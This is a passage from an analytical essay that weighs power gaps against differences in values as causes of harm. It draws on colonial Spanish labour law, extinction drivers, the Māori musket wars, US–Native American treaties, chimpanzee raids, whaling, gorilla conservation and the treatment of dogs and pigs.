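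According to the extracts in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, the laws banned the enslavement of Indigenous people for any reason, including rebellion. They also barred officials from granting new encomiendas and returned existing ones to the Crown when the holder died. If the pearl fisheries couldn't operate without deaths, they were to stop, because "we value much more highly (as is right) the preservation of their lives" than the profit. In the model's terms, Charles was declaring a high weight of care.

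The settlers didn't share it. In Peru, the encomenderos rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, the conqueror's brother. The first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, spent more than 80,000 pesos of royal money on an army, but his own side betrayed him and put him on a ship to Spain before he could use it. He escaped and raised new forces, but was defeated and killed at the battle of Iñaquito, as Morales Cama recounts. In New Spain (roughly Mexico), the viceroy avoided a revolt by not enforcing the disputed clauses. The Crown gave way in 1545 and let encomenderos pass their grants on for another generation, according to Burkholder's *New Laws of 1542*.

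The reform had some effect. Wikipedia's *New Laws* credits it with freeing thousands of Indigenous workers, and the Crown gradually took control of encomiendas in the central parts of the empire. But the Crown then responded to the shortage of workers by imposing forced labour of its own. Macmillan's *Indigenous Population Loss and Economic Exploitation* explains that administrators made a share of each community work for a set period every year, in mines and elsewhere, under a system that officials called *repartimiento* in New Spain and *mita* in Peru.

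Batchelder and Sanchez think the Crown wanted wealth. They argue that it had to pay to defend its colonies against other European powers, and that silver in Spain was easier to defend than people and mines in America, so the Crown gained when settlers turned human labour into treasure quickly. On their account, this is why it kept introducing the most destructive form of the encomienda in each new colony for more than 200 years, although its officials knew the effects. They acknowledge that most historians think the Crown wanted to protect Indigenous people but kept yielding to the settlers and to its own need for money. Yeager also disagrees with them about the Crown's finances, because he finds that the restrictions on encomiendas cost it revenue.

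The revolt fits the more common view better, though it doesn't prove it. A ruler who cared nothing for Indigenous people would have had less reason to risk a war with his own colonists, but Charles also feared that the encomenderos would become a new nobility. Whatever his motive, protecting Indigenous people had become very hard. He cared enough to close a pearl fishery, but not enough to fight all the settlers in Peru and Mexico.

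The Crown also did not decide how a particular village lived. A deed from 1541, which Morales Cama reproduces, makes this almost explicit. In it, Francisco Pizarro granted 3,000 Indigenous people to his half-brother and ordered him to treat them well, as the king commanded. The deed adds that if he failed to, it would weigh on his own conscience and not on the king's or Pizarro's. To predict what happened to those people, a historian would need to know how much the half-brother cared, because the king's opinion mattered only as far as he could enforce it from across an ocean.

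### Extinctions

Harm to other species is easier to sort, because humans want so little of it. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, warned in its *Global Assessment Report* (2019) that about a million species face extinction. It found that on land and in fresh water, changes in land use, above all the spread of farming, had done the most damage since 1970, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting and logging. At sea, direct exploitation, mainly fishing, had done the most. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry et al., 2022) also ranked land and sea use first worldwide and direct exploitation second. Pollution came third, and climate change and invasive species did significantly less damage than the top two.

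Introduced species played a much larger role in past extinctions. IPBES's 2023 assessment of invasive alien species found that they had contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of plants and animals and were the only cause in 16%. The two findings are compatible because many of the recorded extinctions were on islands, where the local species had evolved without predators like rats and cats, while farming and fishing now threaten species almost everywhere.

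These studies sort causes by activity, not intention, so they don't give a percentage for by-products. But none of the leading causes requires anyone to want a species gone. A farmer who clears a forest wants the land. A fishing crew intends to kill individual fish, but it would be better off if the species lasted, and it overfishes partly because other crews will catch any fish it leaves. The encomendero with a few years left on his grant was in much the same position. Some campaigns do aim to get rid of a species. Tasmania's government paid bounties for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that later died out, but it did so to protect sheep. Nearly all human-caused extinction seems to be a by-product of other aims, and hostility for its own sake seems to explain almost none of it.

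It is harder to decide how much of this harm people accepted and how much they disregarded. Someone who would pay slightly more for food that spares a forest, but not twice as much, accepts the loss, while someone who has never thought about the forest disregards it. Introduced species include many cases of the fourth kind, harm done in ignorance. If every introduction had been an innocent mistake, and some certainly were not, ignorance alone would account for the 16% of recorded extinctions in which invasive species were the only driver, and it would have played some part in the 60% to which they contributed.

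### Does indifference count as a value difference?

Values explain very little of the harm described so far if only hostility counts as a value difference. If indifference also counts, a difference in values was necessary for much of that harm, because a stronger side that cared enough would have held back. People who disagree about whether power or values drove a conquest may be using the word "values" differently.

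One argument for the narrow use is that indifference is the absence of a value. Most people give no weight to the welfare of most insects, and it sounds odd to say they disagree with ants about values. Indifference also needs less explanation than hatred, because nobody has to teach a settler not to think about people he has never met.

These are good reasons to keep the two apart, but they don't show that indifference plays no part in causing harm. The Taíno cared whether they lived, and the men who sent them to the mines mostly didn't. That is a difference in what the two sides cared about, however it arose. The practical test is whether more care would have changed the outcome. On Hispaniola it probably would have, since feeding the miners properly or sending fewer of them would have cost the Spaniards only some gold. The answer is less clear for habitat loss. Farmland feeds people, so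 preventing the loss may take much more care, and many people who sincerely like wild animals still buy food grown where those animals used to live.

The extinctions are also a problem for the view that a stronger party is dangerous only if it wants to dominate. People don't clear forests to rule the animals in them. Pinker's version of the view fits the extinctions better than LeCun and Zador's because it also includes amassing resources as a motive. But wanting resources is much more ordinary than wanting to dominate, and a party can want them without wanting anyone to submit.

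### Harm from ignorance

Deaths that nobody foresaw or could prevent don't support either explanation, the power gap or values. The Spaniards who carried smallpox to Mexico in 1520 would have spread it whatever they felt about the people there, and missionaries or merchants could have brought it too. More power to understand and control disease would have saved lives. By 1803, the gap in medical capability had grown, and the Spanish Crown used its advantage to protect people by sending the physician Francisco Javier de Balmis across the Atlantic with smallpox vaccine for its American colonies.

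Europeans could cross the ocean, and so carry germs to the Americas, about three centuries before they could vaccinate anyone there, and much of the damage came from that order of events. Whether "more capability" would have helped therefore depends on which capability is meant.

Knowledge also protects the weaker side only if the people who have it care about them. In 1763, during a war on the Pennsylvania frontier, British officers at Fort Pitt gave Delaware envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital, hoping to infect them. Because the officers knew that smallpox was contagious, they could try to cause on purpose a harm that had been accidental.

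Some ignorance results from indifference, because a party that doesn't care about the victims has no reason to find out what is happening to them. The New Laws ordered the colonial courts to inquire continually into ill-treatment, as a ruler who cared would do. Before treating a harm as unforeseen, a historian should therefore check whether the stronger side tried to find out about it and how it responded to any reports.

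## Cases in which the power gap changed and values did not

History has no perfect example of the power gap changing for an unrelated reason while the stronger side's values stayed the same, but three cases are close enough to study in detail: the wars among Māori after guns reached New Zealand, the shift from treaties to battles between the United States and Native American nations, and killings among wild chimpanzees. In each case, the two sides' goals already conflicted.

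### Muskets in New Zealand

Māori tribes fought each other long before Europeans arrived. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, these wars were often ritualised and killed relatively few people. Warriors fought hand to hand with clubs in autumn, after storing food for the winter. They fought for land, booty and *mana* (status), and to avenge insults. Then European traders began selling muskets, and some tribes got them years before others.

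The first muskets were little use. Around 1807–8, the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took muskets into battle against Ngāti Whātua, who had only traditional weapons but won with a well-planned ambush. Two brothers of the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika died in the fighting (Keane, *Musket wars*). The muskets that traders sold were often old and slow to reload, and their owners had too little powder to practise. They were also expensive. As late as 1820, one cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs.

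Hongi returned from Sydney in 1821 with about 300 muskets. That year he attacked Ngāti Pāoa in what is now Auckland. In 1822 he heavily defeated Ngāti Maru and the Waikato tribes, and in 1823 he defeated Te Arawa on an island in Lake Rotorua. He beat Ngāti Whātua in 1825, and within another year Ngāpuhi had killed the chief who led the ambush of 1807–8. Ngāpuhi had wanted revenge on Ngāti Whātua for well over a decade, and the muskets gave them the means. This order of events is the best reason to think that the power gap mattered.

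Keane estimates that the wars caused around 20,000 deaths, directly and indirectly, though nobody knows the true number. The starting population was perhaps 100,000, so the deaths were equal to about a fifth of it.

Ngāpuhi's advantage didn't last. Their rivals also traded for muskets and rebuilt their *pā* (fortified villages) to withstand gunfire, with a trench and firing positions behind the inner fence. Other tribes beat Ngāpuhi war parties in 1828, 1831 and 1832. The Ngāti Toa leader Te Rauparaha conquered much of the South Island, but found Ngāi Tahu much harder to fight once they had muskets too. NZHistory concludes that there were no more easy victories once all the tribes had muskets. One-sided defeats therefore became common as the gap opened and rare as it closed, and two such changes are harder to dismiss as coincidence than one.

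Several other things changed around the same time. Hongi died in 1828, and no successor could raise as many warriors. Long campaigns and European diseases were wearing everyone down by the 1830s. Missionaries were also converting many Māori in that decade, which may have changed what people wanted from war. The original gap was itself a result of Hongi's aims, since he acquired guns in order to use them. The end of the gap is better evidence in this respect, because his rivals armed themselves largely in response to the danger he posed.

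### Custom and potatoes

The historian Angela Ballara questions the name "musket wars" for these conflicts between Māori tribes. In her book *Taua* ("war parties"), she argues that the wars were about *tikanga*, or custom, and often settled old scores. According to NZHistory's summary of her account, the tribes would have fought anyway, and the musket was a new technology that made their conflicts more destructive.

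If the same customs drove the fighting before and after 1818, guns may not have caused the wars. But those customs can't by themselves explain why so many more people died afterwards, which makes the case more useful as a natural experiment. Custom probably also multiplied the effect of the guns, because every killing gave the victim's relatives another death to avenge.

A bigger problem for the musket explanation is that Ballara and another historian, James Belich, think potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed. Ritual required men, who were also the warriors, to grow the traditional crop, *kūmara* (sweet potato). Women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also produced more food per hectare, so men had more time to fight and war parties could carry enough food to travel much further. Some North Island tribes fought as far away as the southern end of the South Island.

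Potatoes made every tribe more capable, while the early muskets gave a few tribes an advantage over the rest. Some of the 20,000 deaths may have resulted from greater capability on all sides instead of a wider gap between tribes. Nobody can separate the two effects cleanly, because tribes bought muskets partly with surplus potatoes.

### Relatives and strangers

Hongi didn't always use his guns. In 1819, he and the northern Ngāpuhi fought southern Ngāpuhi under another chief, Te Morenga. They had access to muskets but fought with traditional weapons, because the two groups were close kin and wanted to avoid many deaths. About a year earlier, when Ngāpuhi already owned a significant number of muskets, Hongi and Te Morenga had led a successful raid together into the Bay of Plenty. The weapons available were much the same in both years, but in 1819 Hongi was fighting his own kin.

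This looks like a clear case of greater care preventing harm, but self-interest may explain part of it, because anyone who brought a musket to the fight of 1819 could expect the other side to bring muskets too. Kinship did not restrain people everywhere. In 1826–27, Ngāi Tahu groups on Banks Peninsula fought a feud so bitter that it became known as *kai huanga*, "eat relations". It ended only when Te Rauparaha threatened them all.

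The most one-sided attack came in 1835, when Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama invaded Rēkohu, the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of the mainland. The Moriori living there had an ancestral law against killing. Their elders met to decide whether to set it aside, and they kept it. The invaders killed some of the Moriori and enslaved the rest. The Moriori population fell from about 1,700 in 1835 to 101 in 1862, after killings, forced labour and disease.

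Ngāti Tama had themselves lost to Waikato in 1821. In 1826 Waikato invaded Taranaki, where Ngāti Tama had settled, and drove several groups south. Ngāti Tama could do what they did in the Chathams without becoming crueller, because the people they met there were weaker than they were.

Moriori pacifism made the invasion easier, but it is hard to say by how much. The Moriori had no guns, so they might have lost even if they had fought. Still, they outnumbered the roughly 900 invaders, who came in two separate shiploads, and a determined attack on the first might have made the conquest much harder. People who refuse to fight are easier to overcome than equally well-equipped people who fight back, so the victims' values can widen a capability gap.

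A group can have a decisive advantage without new weapons. On the Great Plains of North America, horses and guns also reached some peoples before others, and *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* (Benson 2006) argues that those who got horses early had a temporary advantage over their neighbours in hunting and war. But it also describes Crow Creek, a village in South Dakota where attackers killed about 500 people around 1325. Neither side had horses or guns, so surprise or numbers may have been enough to give the attackers a decisive advantage.

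### The raid-or-trade model

Benson's account adapts a model that the economists Anderson and McChesney built for a different conflict. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), they asked why the United States acquired Native American land mostly by treaty at first and mostly by force later. They assumed that both sides would rather not fight, so they needed to explain why fighting became more common.

In their model, settlers and a tribe both have a claim to the same land. Each side first decides whether to press its claim or drop it. If both press, they either negotiate or fight. Fighting is usually expensive for everyone, so both sides can gain by agreeing to a division of the land that roughly matches what they would have ended up with after a war, without having the war. They can both do better by negotiating if

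F₁ + F₂ > N₁ + N₂

F₁ and F₂ are what the settlers and the tribe would each lose by fighting, and N₁ and N₂ are what they would each spend on negotiating. This simple version assumes that both sides value the land equally and agree about who would win. Benson's version adds terms for how much each side values the land.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The settlers would certainly win the land, which is worth 100, and the tribe would lose the land and another 40 in the fighting.

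| Settlers' cost of fighting | Cost of negotiating, each side | Most the settlers would pay | Least the tribe would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 80 | −30 | sale, possibly at a good price |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | −30 | sale at a low price |
| 5 | 10 | −5 | −30 | tribe gives up the land unpaid, and something more |
| 5 | 30 | −25 | −10 | war |

In the first row, the settlers would keep 10 after winning a war (100 − 90). Negotiating costs them 10, so they would rather buy the land at any price under 80. A negative price means the tribe hands over something else of value along with the land. The tribe may accept this because in a war it would lose the land anyway, plus another 40.

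In the first three rows, the power gap grows a lot and the tribe gets worse terms, but nobody fights. War breaks out only in the last row, where negotiating now costs more than fighting. That might happen because nobody can tell who has the right to sell the land, or because neither side trusts the other to keep its promises. The model therefore predicts that a wider gap brings worse terms for the weaker side, but not always more battles. Anyone who measures harm by counting battles will miss those worse terms.

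### Treaties and battles

Anderson and McChesney set out to explain why the United States shifted from making treaties with Native American nations to fighting them. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States signed more treaties with these nations than it fought battles against them in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties for the next three decades, and the number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War.

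Their main explanation is the growth of a standing army. Settlers who wanted land used to have to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate, whereas federal soldiers fought at the taxpayer's expense. Anderson tested this explanation in a book published a year after the article, using a statistical model of the number of battles per year. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, reports an increase of almost 11 battles a year from the Mexican War of 1846–48, and of about 25 a year from the Civil War.

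Those are large effects, but a lot else happened in the same years. The Mexican War enlarged the army, but it also brought the United States an enormous western territory, home to many nations that American troops had never fought. The Civil War years brought the Homestead Act and the first transcontinental railway. Congress abolished treaty-making in 1871, so the disappearance of treaties after that year is not evidence about anyone's preference for raiding. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, trace the abolition partly to the House of Representatives, which resented having to fund treaties it had no say in.

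Anderson and McChesney also thought the army had its own reasons to fight. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical article about federal policy on the frontier, quotes their claim that a standing army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare". The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* quotes General William Tecumseh Sherman, who complained in 1866 that he did not see how "we can make a decent excuse for an Indian war".

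If they are right, the army changed the goals of whoever made the decisions as well as the power gap. It made war cheaper for settlers, but it also gave more influence to people who gained from war. To separate the two effects, a historian would need a period in which the army grew but its officers had no more say over when to fight, and neither war provides one.

Unclear land claims might also explain why there were more battles, without any change in the balance of power. Many eastern nations farmed, and their neighbours recognised their boundaries, so a buyer knew whom to deal with. Plains nations that followed the bison had more trouble enforcing their claims, which would have made negotiation harder as the frontier moved west. However, clear claims didn't protect the Cherokee, whose land in Georgia was cultivated and productive. In 1835 a minority of Cherokee signed a treaty giving it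 up. According to Carlos and her colleagues, the treaty was invalid under both Cherokee and American law, but the army marched the Cherokee to Oklahoma anyway. Benson also points out that some Plains peoples farmed individual plots in the river valleys that their communities recognised. Unclear claims may have produced some of the battles, but they can't explain why people with clear claims lost their land.

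The other rival explanation is racism. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* blames the generals' contempt for Native Americans, along with the railways' political influence. Sherman spoke openly of extermination, and in 1862 General John Pope announced that he meant to "utterly exterminate the Sioux". This hostility surely made the wars more brutal.

It is less clear that contempt was new. In 1816, Secretary of War William Crawford ordered his commanders to keep squatters off Native American land, and in the same order he called the people who lived there "savage" neighbours. Carlos, Feir and Redish think Indigenous nations still had a military advantage in the early republic. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that an Indian war was "too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few intruders, and he expected sending troops against the intruders to cost less. Officials could therefore look down on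 their neighbours and still leave them alone when fighting them was expensive. This supports the power explanation, though contempt may also have turned into hatred over the century.

### What the treaties took

The treaties themselves provide better evidence. The political scientist Arthur Spirling collected about 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911. He used software to compare their wording and place each one on a scale from mild to harsh, according to what it required of the tribe. He was testing whether the reform of 1871 had made a difference, and he found little sign that it had (Spirling 2014, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*). Terms had started to get harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker.

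So the terms got harsher while treaties still outnumbered battles, as the middle rows of the table would suggest. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes the early treaties as a practical alternative for colonisers who couldn't win by force. After 1812, the balance of population shifted towards the European Americans, and a buyer's market developed in which fraud and duress were common. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) also concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

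Spirling's scale measures the wording of treaties, so it can't show whether the government kept its promises. In California, more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties in 1851 and expected to keep about 8.5 million acres. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation.

The growth of the settler population, from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million by 1870, widened the power gap by strengthening the United States, but it also increased demand for land. Carlos and her colleagues found that a nation was more likely to lose its land in a given decade if a neighbouring county had even a thin settler population. This could be because settlers made the government stronger, or because they wanted farms.

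Events in Michigan suggest that demand for land mattered separately from the power gap. By 1838, federal officials were urging Indigenous communities there to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. The United States was no weaker in Michigan than in Georgia, but its citizens probably wanted the land less because of the climate and soil.

The American case is good evidence that a weaker side gives things up on worse terms when the power gap widens. It is weaker evidence that the army's growth caused the wars, because the army's interests and the settlers' demand for land changed along with the army's strength.

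### Chimpanzee raids

Chimpanzees come closer to a case where only power changes. They live in communities that defend territories, but they spend the day in smaller parties whose membership keeps changing. A male might travel with eight others in the morning and be alone by the afternoon. His chance of winning a fight against the neighbouring community drops within those few hours, while his attitude to it presumably stays the same.

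In *Evolution of coalitionary killing* (1999), the primatologist Richard Wrangham used the *imbalance-of-power hypothesis* to explain why chimpanzees sometimes kill their neighbours. He proposed that two conditions are each necessary and together sufficient: the groups are hostile to each other, and one party is so much stronger that it can attack with almost no risk of injury. When the risk of killing a rival is low enough, natural selection will favour animals that do it, because their community gains an advantage over its neighbours. "Hostile" here describes behaviour, as nobody knows whether a chimpanzee wants its victim to suffer or just wants it gone.

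In an experiment published in 2001, Michael Wilson, Marc Hauser and Wrangham tested part of the hypothesis on a wild chimpanzee community in Uganda's Kibale National Park. They played the call of a single unfamiliar male from a hidden loudspeaker. Parties with three or more adult males consistently answered with a loud chorus and approached the speaker together. Smaller parties usually kept quiet, and they approached less often and more slowly. The call's location within the territory and the males' rank made no clear difference.

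This experiment is a much better test than anything available for human wars, because the researchers controlled the intruder and the timing. But they didn't control the size of the parties. Males may gather in larger numbers when food is plentiful, for example, and well-fed males might be bolder whatever their numbers. The experiment also measured willingness to approach, which is very different from killing.

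The largest collection of evidence on killing among chimpanzees is a 2014 study in *Nature* by Wilson and 29 colleagues. They combined records from 18 communities, some going back five decades, and counted 152 killings. Researchers had seen 58 of these and inferred or suspected the rest. About two thirds of the killings were attacks on members of other communities. The median ratio of attackers to victims was eight to one.

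That ratio comes only from encounters that ended in a death, so by itself it doesn't show that outnumbering someone causes an attack. If large parties also often met lone strangers and let them go, the imbalance would matter less than it seems. The loudspeaker experiment helps because it includes the parties that held back.

Human interference doesn't look like the main cause of the killings, though some anthropologists blame it because researchers fed some of these chimpanzees, and loggers and farmers crowded others. Brian Ferguson defends a version of this view in *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023). Wilson and his colleagues found that killing rates were unrelated to their measures of human disturbance, and were higher where there were more males and where chimpanzees lived at higher density. Their measures of disturbance were fairly crude, so the dispute continues.

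Newer field data suggest that chimpanzees who kill their neighbors can gain territory and raise more surviving young. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler reported in 2010 on Ngogo, an unusually large community in the same park. Over ten years, they saw its members kill or fatally wound 18 chimpanzees from other groups and inferred three more killings. The community then took over the area where many of the victims had lived, expanding its territory by about 22%. In 2025, Brian Wood and colleagues compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and the share of infants who died before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. Better food is the likely reason, though Ngogo is only one community and the improvement may have had other causes too.

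The community later split in two. In 2021, Aaron Sandel and Watts described how males from one part had killed a male from the other, whom they had lived alongside for years. They had always been able to outnumber him, so the breakdown in relations seems to have made him a target. This supports Wrangham's view that an imbalance of power alone isn't enough to lead to a killing.

### Bonobos

Bonobos and chimpanzees are about equally closely related to humans and have similar physical and mental abilities. The 2014 study included four bonobo communities and found only one suspected killing. Researchers have spent much less time watching bonobos, so some killings may have gone unseen, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference from chimpanzees.

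Wrangham's original explanation for the contrast between the two species was partly about power, rather than values alone. Bonobos travel in larger and more stable parties, so a male is seldom alone when he meets a group of strangers, and opportunities for low-risk attacks arise less often.

Bonobos aren't especially gentle. In a 2024 comparison of wild males, Maud Mouginot and colleagues found that bonobos committed nearly three times as many aggressive acts as chimpanzees. But male bonobos formed coalitions in only about 1% of these acts, compared with 13% for chimpanzees. Because male bonobos so rarely attack together, they will seldom outnumber a victim eight to one.

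Opportunity is probably only part of the explanation. In 2023, Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck described two neighbouring bonobo groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that often spent time together. Members of the two groups groomed each other, shared food and sometimes formed alliances. Bonobos that mix this freely must often be outnumbered by members of the other group, yet they aren't killed. Bonobos therefore seem to differ from chimpanzees in both of Wrangham's conditions, with less hostility between groups and fewer lone victims. We can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributes.

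### When goals already conflict

All three cases support the limited claim that a wider power gap makes the weaker party's losses larger or more likely when the two parties already want things at each other's expense and the stronger one cares little about the weaker. The evidence is strongest for chimpanzees, where the gap can change within a day, and fairly strong for Māori, where it opened and then closed. For the United States, the evidence of an effect is more convincing for treaty terms than for the number of wars.

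The harm is not always violent. Ngāpuhi's advantage led to massacres, while the American advantage often led to bad treaties. A very large gap can be peaceful, because a weaker side with no chance of winning may give in without a fight. Peace between unequal parties is therefore poor evidence that the weaker one is doing well.

In these cases, stronger groups also showed restraint without losing power. In a fight among Ngāpuhi, Hongi's people did not use their muskets against their relatives, and outnumbered bonobos survive encounters with their neighbours. These examples are suggestive, but they also have the most obvious alternative explanations, because both sides in the fight could have used guns and bonobos rarely attack in groups.

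A narrower power gap may have helped Māori against the British. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by a writer who claims no expertise, judges that Māori fared less badly than Aboriginal Australians, who faced the same empire. By the time the British sought to govern New Zealand, Māori had muskets and strong fortifications, and they got a treaty that preserved some of their land rights, while the British treated Australia as nobody's land. But Māori also had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. Britain also settled New Zealand about 50 years later, when a humanitarian movement had made the treatment of Aboriginal Australians an embarrassment at home, so the British may not have cared equally about the two peoples.

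## Cases in which values differed and the power gap did not

Either power or values could explain why Māori fared less badly under the British than Aboriginal Australians did. It would be easier to tell which mattered in a case where the stronger side kept or increased its advantage but treated a weaker group better than it had before, or better than it treated another group that was just as weak. A narrower power gap couldn't explain the better treatment.

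A powerful party can also hold back because it has less to gain by going ahead. In the model, the settler who found a cheap way to irrigate the plain next door spared the valley without caring any more about its inhabitants. To tell whether a change in values explains the restraint, we therefore also need to know what the powerful party stood to gain.

### Whales

By the early twentieth century, whalers had explosive harpoons and ships that could process a carcass at sea, and they could catch almost any whale in any ocean. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999. About 2.05 million of these were in the Southern Hemisphere, according to Scientific American. Soviet fleets killed 534,204 of these whales and hid 178,811 of them from the International Whaling Commission, which sets the rules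 for whaling. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* reports that Soviet fleets killed nearly 18 times as many humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere as they declared.

In 1982, the Commission's members voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling, and the ban took effect in 1986. Some populations have since recovered well. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell to about 450 in the 1950s and numbered about 25,000 by 2019. Antarctic blue whales have also increased but remain a small fraction of their original number.

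*Did regulation save the whales?* (Schneider and Pearce, 2005) suggests that economics did more for the whales than the moratorium did. The timing supports this. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway all gave up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s, before "save the whales" became a popular cause, because they could no longer find enough whales to pay for the voyages. The Commission had also banned the hunting of Southern Hemisphere humpbacks in 1963, so their recovery could begin before the moratorium. Many of the countries that voted for the moratorium had no whaling fleet.

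Cheap substitutes alone are a less convincing explanation. Petroleum weakened the market for whale oil in the late nineteenth century, and American whaling declined. But Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Modern Whaling*, describe a large Norwegian industry that grew up in the same years to hunt whales for oil. Margarine and new ways of hardening oils then created fresh demand, according to an essay on the website Resilience. Most of the whales were killed after petroleum came into use, and whale oil lost its importance only after vegetable oils and synthetic lubricants had replaced it in one use after another.

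Scarcity does not reliably protect whales from people who care only about money. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that if a whale population grows by 3% a year and money in the bank earns 6%, whalers can make the most money by killing every whale and banking the proceeds, as long as even the last whales sell for more than they cost to catch.

Concern for whales probably matters more now than it did in the 1960s. Humpbacks are plentiful again in several oceans, yet nearly all the countries that used to hunt them leave them alone. There is still something to gain from whaling, since Norway, Iceland and Japan have resumed it commercially, and Japan added fin whales to its catch in 2024. But the gain is small, so giving it up takes little concern. Nathaniel Philbrick, who has written a history of whaling, told Freakonomics Radio that nobody seemed to see whales as majestic creatures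 "as long as our economic welfare depended on whales".

The same countries find it harder to stop killing whales by accident. Only about 380 North Atlantic right whales remained in 2024, and their main causes of death are ship strikes and entanglement in fishing gear. Protecting them requires slowing ships and changing how lobster is caught, which costs people more today than giving up whale meat does.

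### Gorillas

Humans could wipe out any gorilla population if they set out to, but they have treated some gorillas much better than others.

| Population | Latest estimate | Trend | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas | 1,063 (counts from 2015 and 2018) | Up from fewer than 620 in the 1980s | Daily guards, veterinary care, tourism income |
| Grauer's gorillas | Fewer than 7,000 | Down about 60% in 20 years | War, mining camps, hunting for meat |
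| Western lowland gorillas | 362,000 (in 2013) | Falling by 2.7% a year | Hunting, Ebola, loss of forest |

The trends for the first two populations come from Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), which announced an assessment by more than 60 experts. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) gives the count of mountain gorillas and reports further growth in early results from a new census. AP's *Scientists find lots of gorillas in census, also see decline* and WCS's *Massive Study Across Western Equatorial Africa Finds More Gorillas and Chimpanzees* both describe the study that produced the figures for western lowland gorillas. That population was shrinking by 2.7% a year, a loss of about 9,800 gorillas, which is roughly nine times the number of mountain gorillas alive.

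None of these counts is exact. The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* warns that the 2018 survey used a new method, which may have found gorillas that earlier surveys missed. Estimates for Grauer's gorillas have varied even more. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre et al., 2016) put them at 3,800, down from 16,900 before the war in eastern Congo. The Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund's *New study suggests there may be more Grauer's gorillas than previously estimated* attributes a later, higher estimate entirely to researchers surveying more places.

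The best evidence that protection works comes from the Virunga Mountains. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared gorillas that were used to people with gorillas that were not, in the same forest, between 1967 and 2008. Rangers patrolled the whole area and removed snares, but only the gorillas used to people had daily guards and veterinary care. Their numbers grew by 4.1% a year, while the others declined by 0.7% a year. Veterinary care could explain up to 40% of the difference, and the team attributes most of the rest to protection from poachers.

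Nobody assigned gorillas to the two groups at random, and *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* notes that differences in vegetation may also have affected growth. But Robbins and her colleagues found no sign that food limited breeding, so protection is still the most likely explanation.

The gorillas' recovery took more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres of park, over 20 times the global average. Across all 450 square kilometres, that is at least 225 people looking after about 400 gorillas. The Guardian's *Gorillas on the Rise* reports that the recovery has also led to human deaths.

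Tourism pays for much of the gorillas' protection. In 2008, nearly 20,000 people visited gorillas in Rwanda, bringing the park service about $8 million. Ugandan communities near the parks receive a share of the income, and The Observer's *Gorilla tourism quietly rebuilding communities around Bwindi* (2026) describes the resulting jobs and infrastructure. A villager may therefore stop setting snares because a live gorilla is now worth more to him, even if he cares no more about gorillas than before. But tourism income is unreliable in wartime, and Robbins and colleagues report that money from conservation charities was especially important then. The donors got no income from the gorillas, so some people clearly did care about them.

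Grauer's gorillas had fewer such protectors, and the people around them had more to gain from killing them. Armed groups in Congolese mining camps ate Grauer's gorillas, whereas mountain gorillas have not traditionally been hunted for meat. Where local communities protected their forests, the gorillas' numbers stayed fairly stable despite the war. Some losses among western gorillas had nothing to do with anyone's values. Gavi's *Are gorillas in the DRC at risk amid the human Ebola outbreak?* reports that Ebola killed about 5,000 of them around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo.

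Protecting one weak group can also hurt another. When Uganda turned two gorilla forests into national parks in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived there as hunter-gatherers for generations, and gave them almost no compensation.

### Dogs and pigs

Humans have almost complete control over dogs and pigs. People slaughter roughly 1.5 billion pigs a year worldwide. By rough estimates, they kill up to about 30 million dogs a year for meat, nearly all in Asia. American slaughterhouses kill about 130 million pigs a year, while American shelters put down about 334,000 dogs in 2024, mostly because nobody would adopt them.

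A difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain why people treat dogs better than pigs. Pigs can learn to move a cursor on a screen with a joystick, though less well than monkeys. In one Hungarian experiment, pet pigs were faster than pet dogs at opening a box with food inside. When the researchers made the box impossible to open, the dogs turned to the humans more, while the pigs kept working at it. Dogs are better at reading and responding to people, which makes them easier to love but doesn't mean they suffer more.

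American law treats dogs and pigs differently. Federal law has banned killing dogs for food since 2018, with an exception for Native American religious ceremonies. The main federal animal welfare law leaves out animals raised for food, and most states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws. Slaughterhouses do have to stun pigs before killing them.

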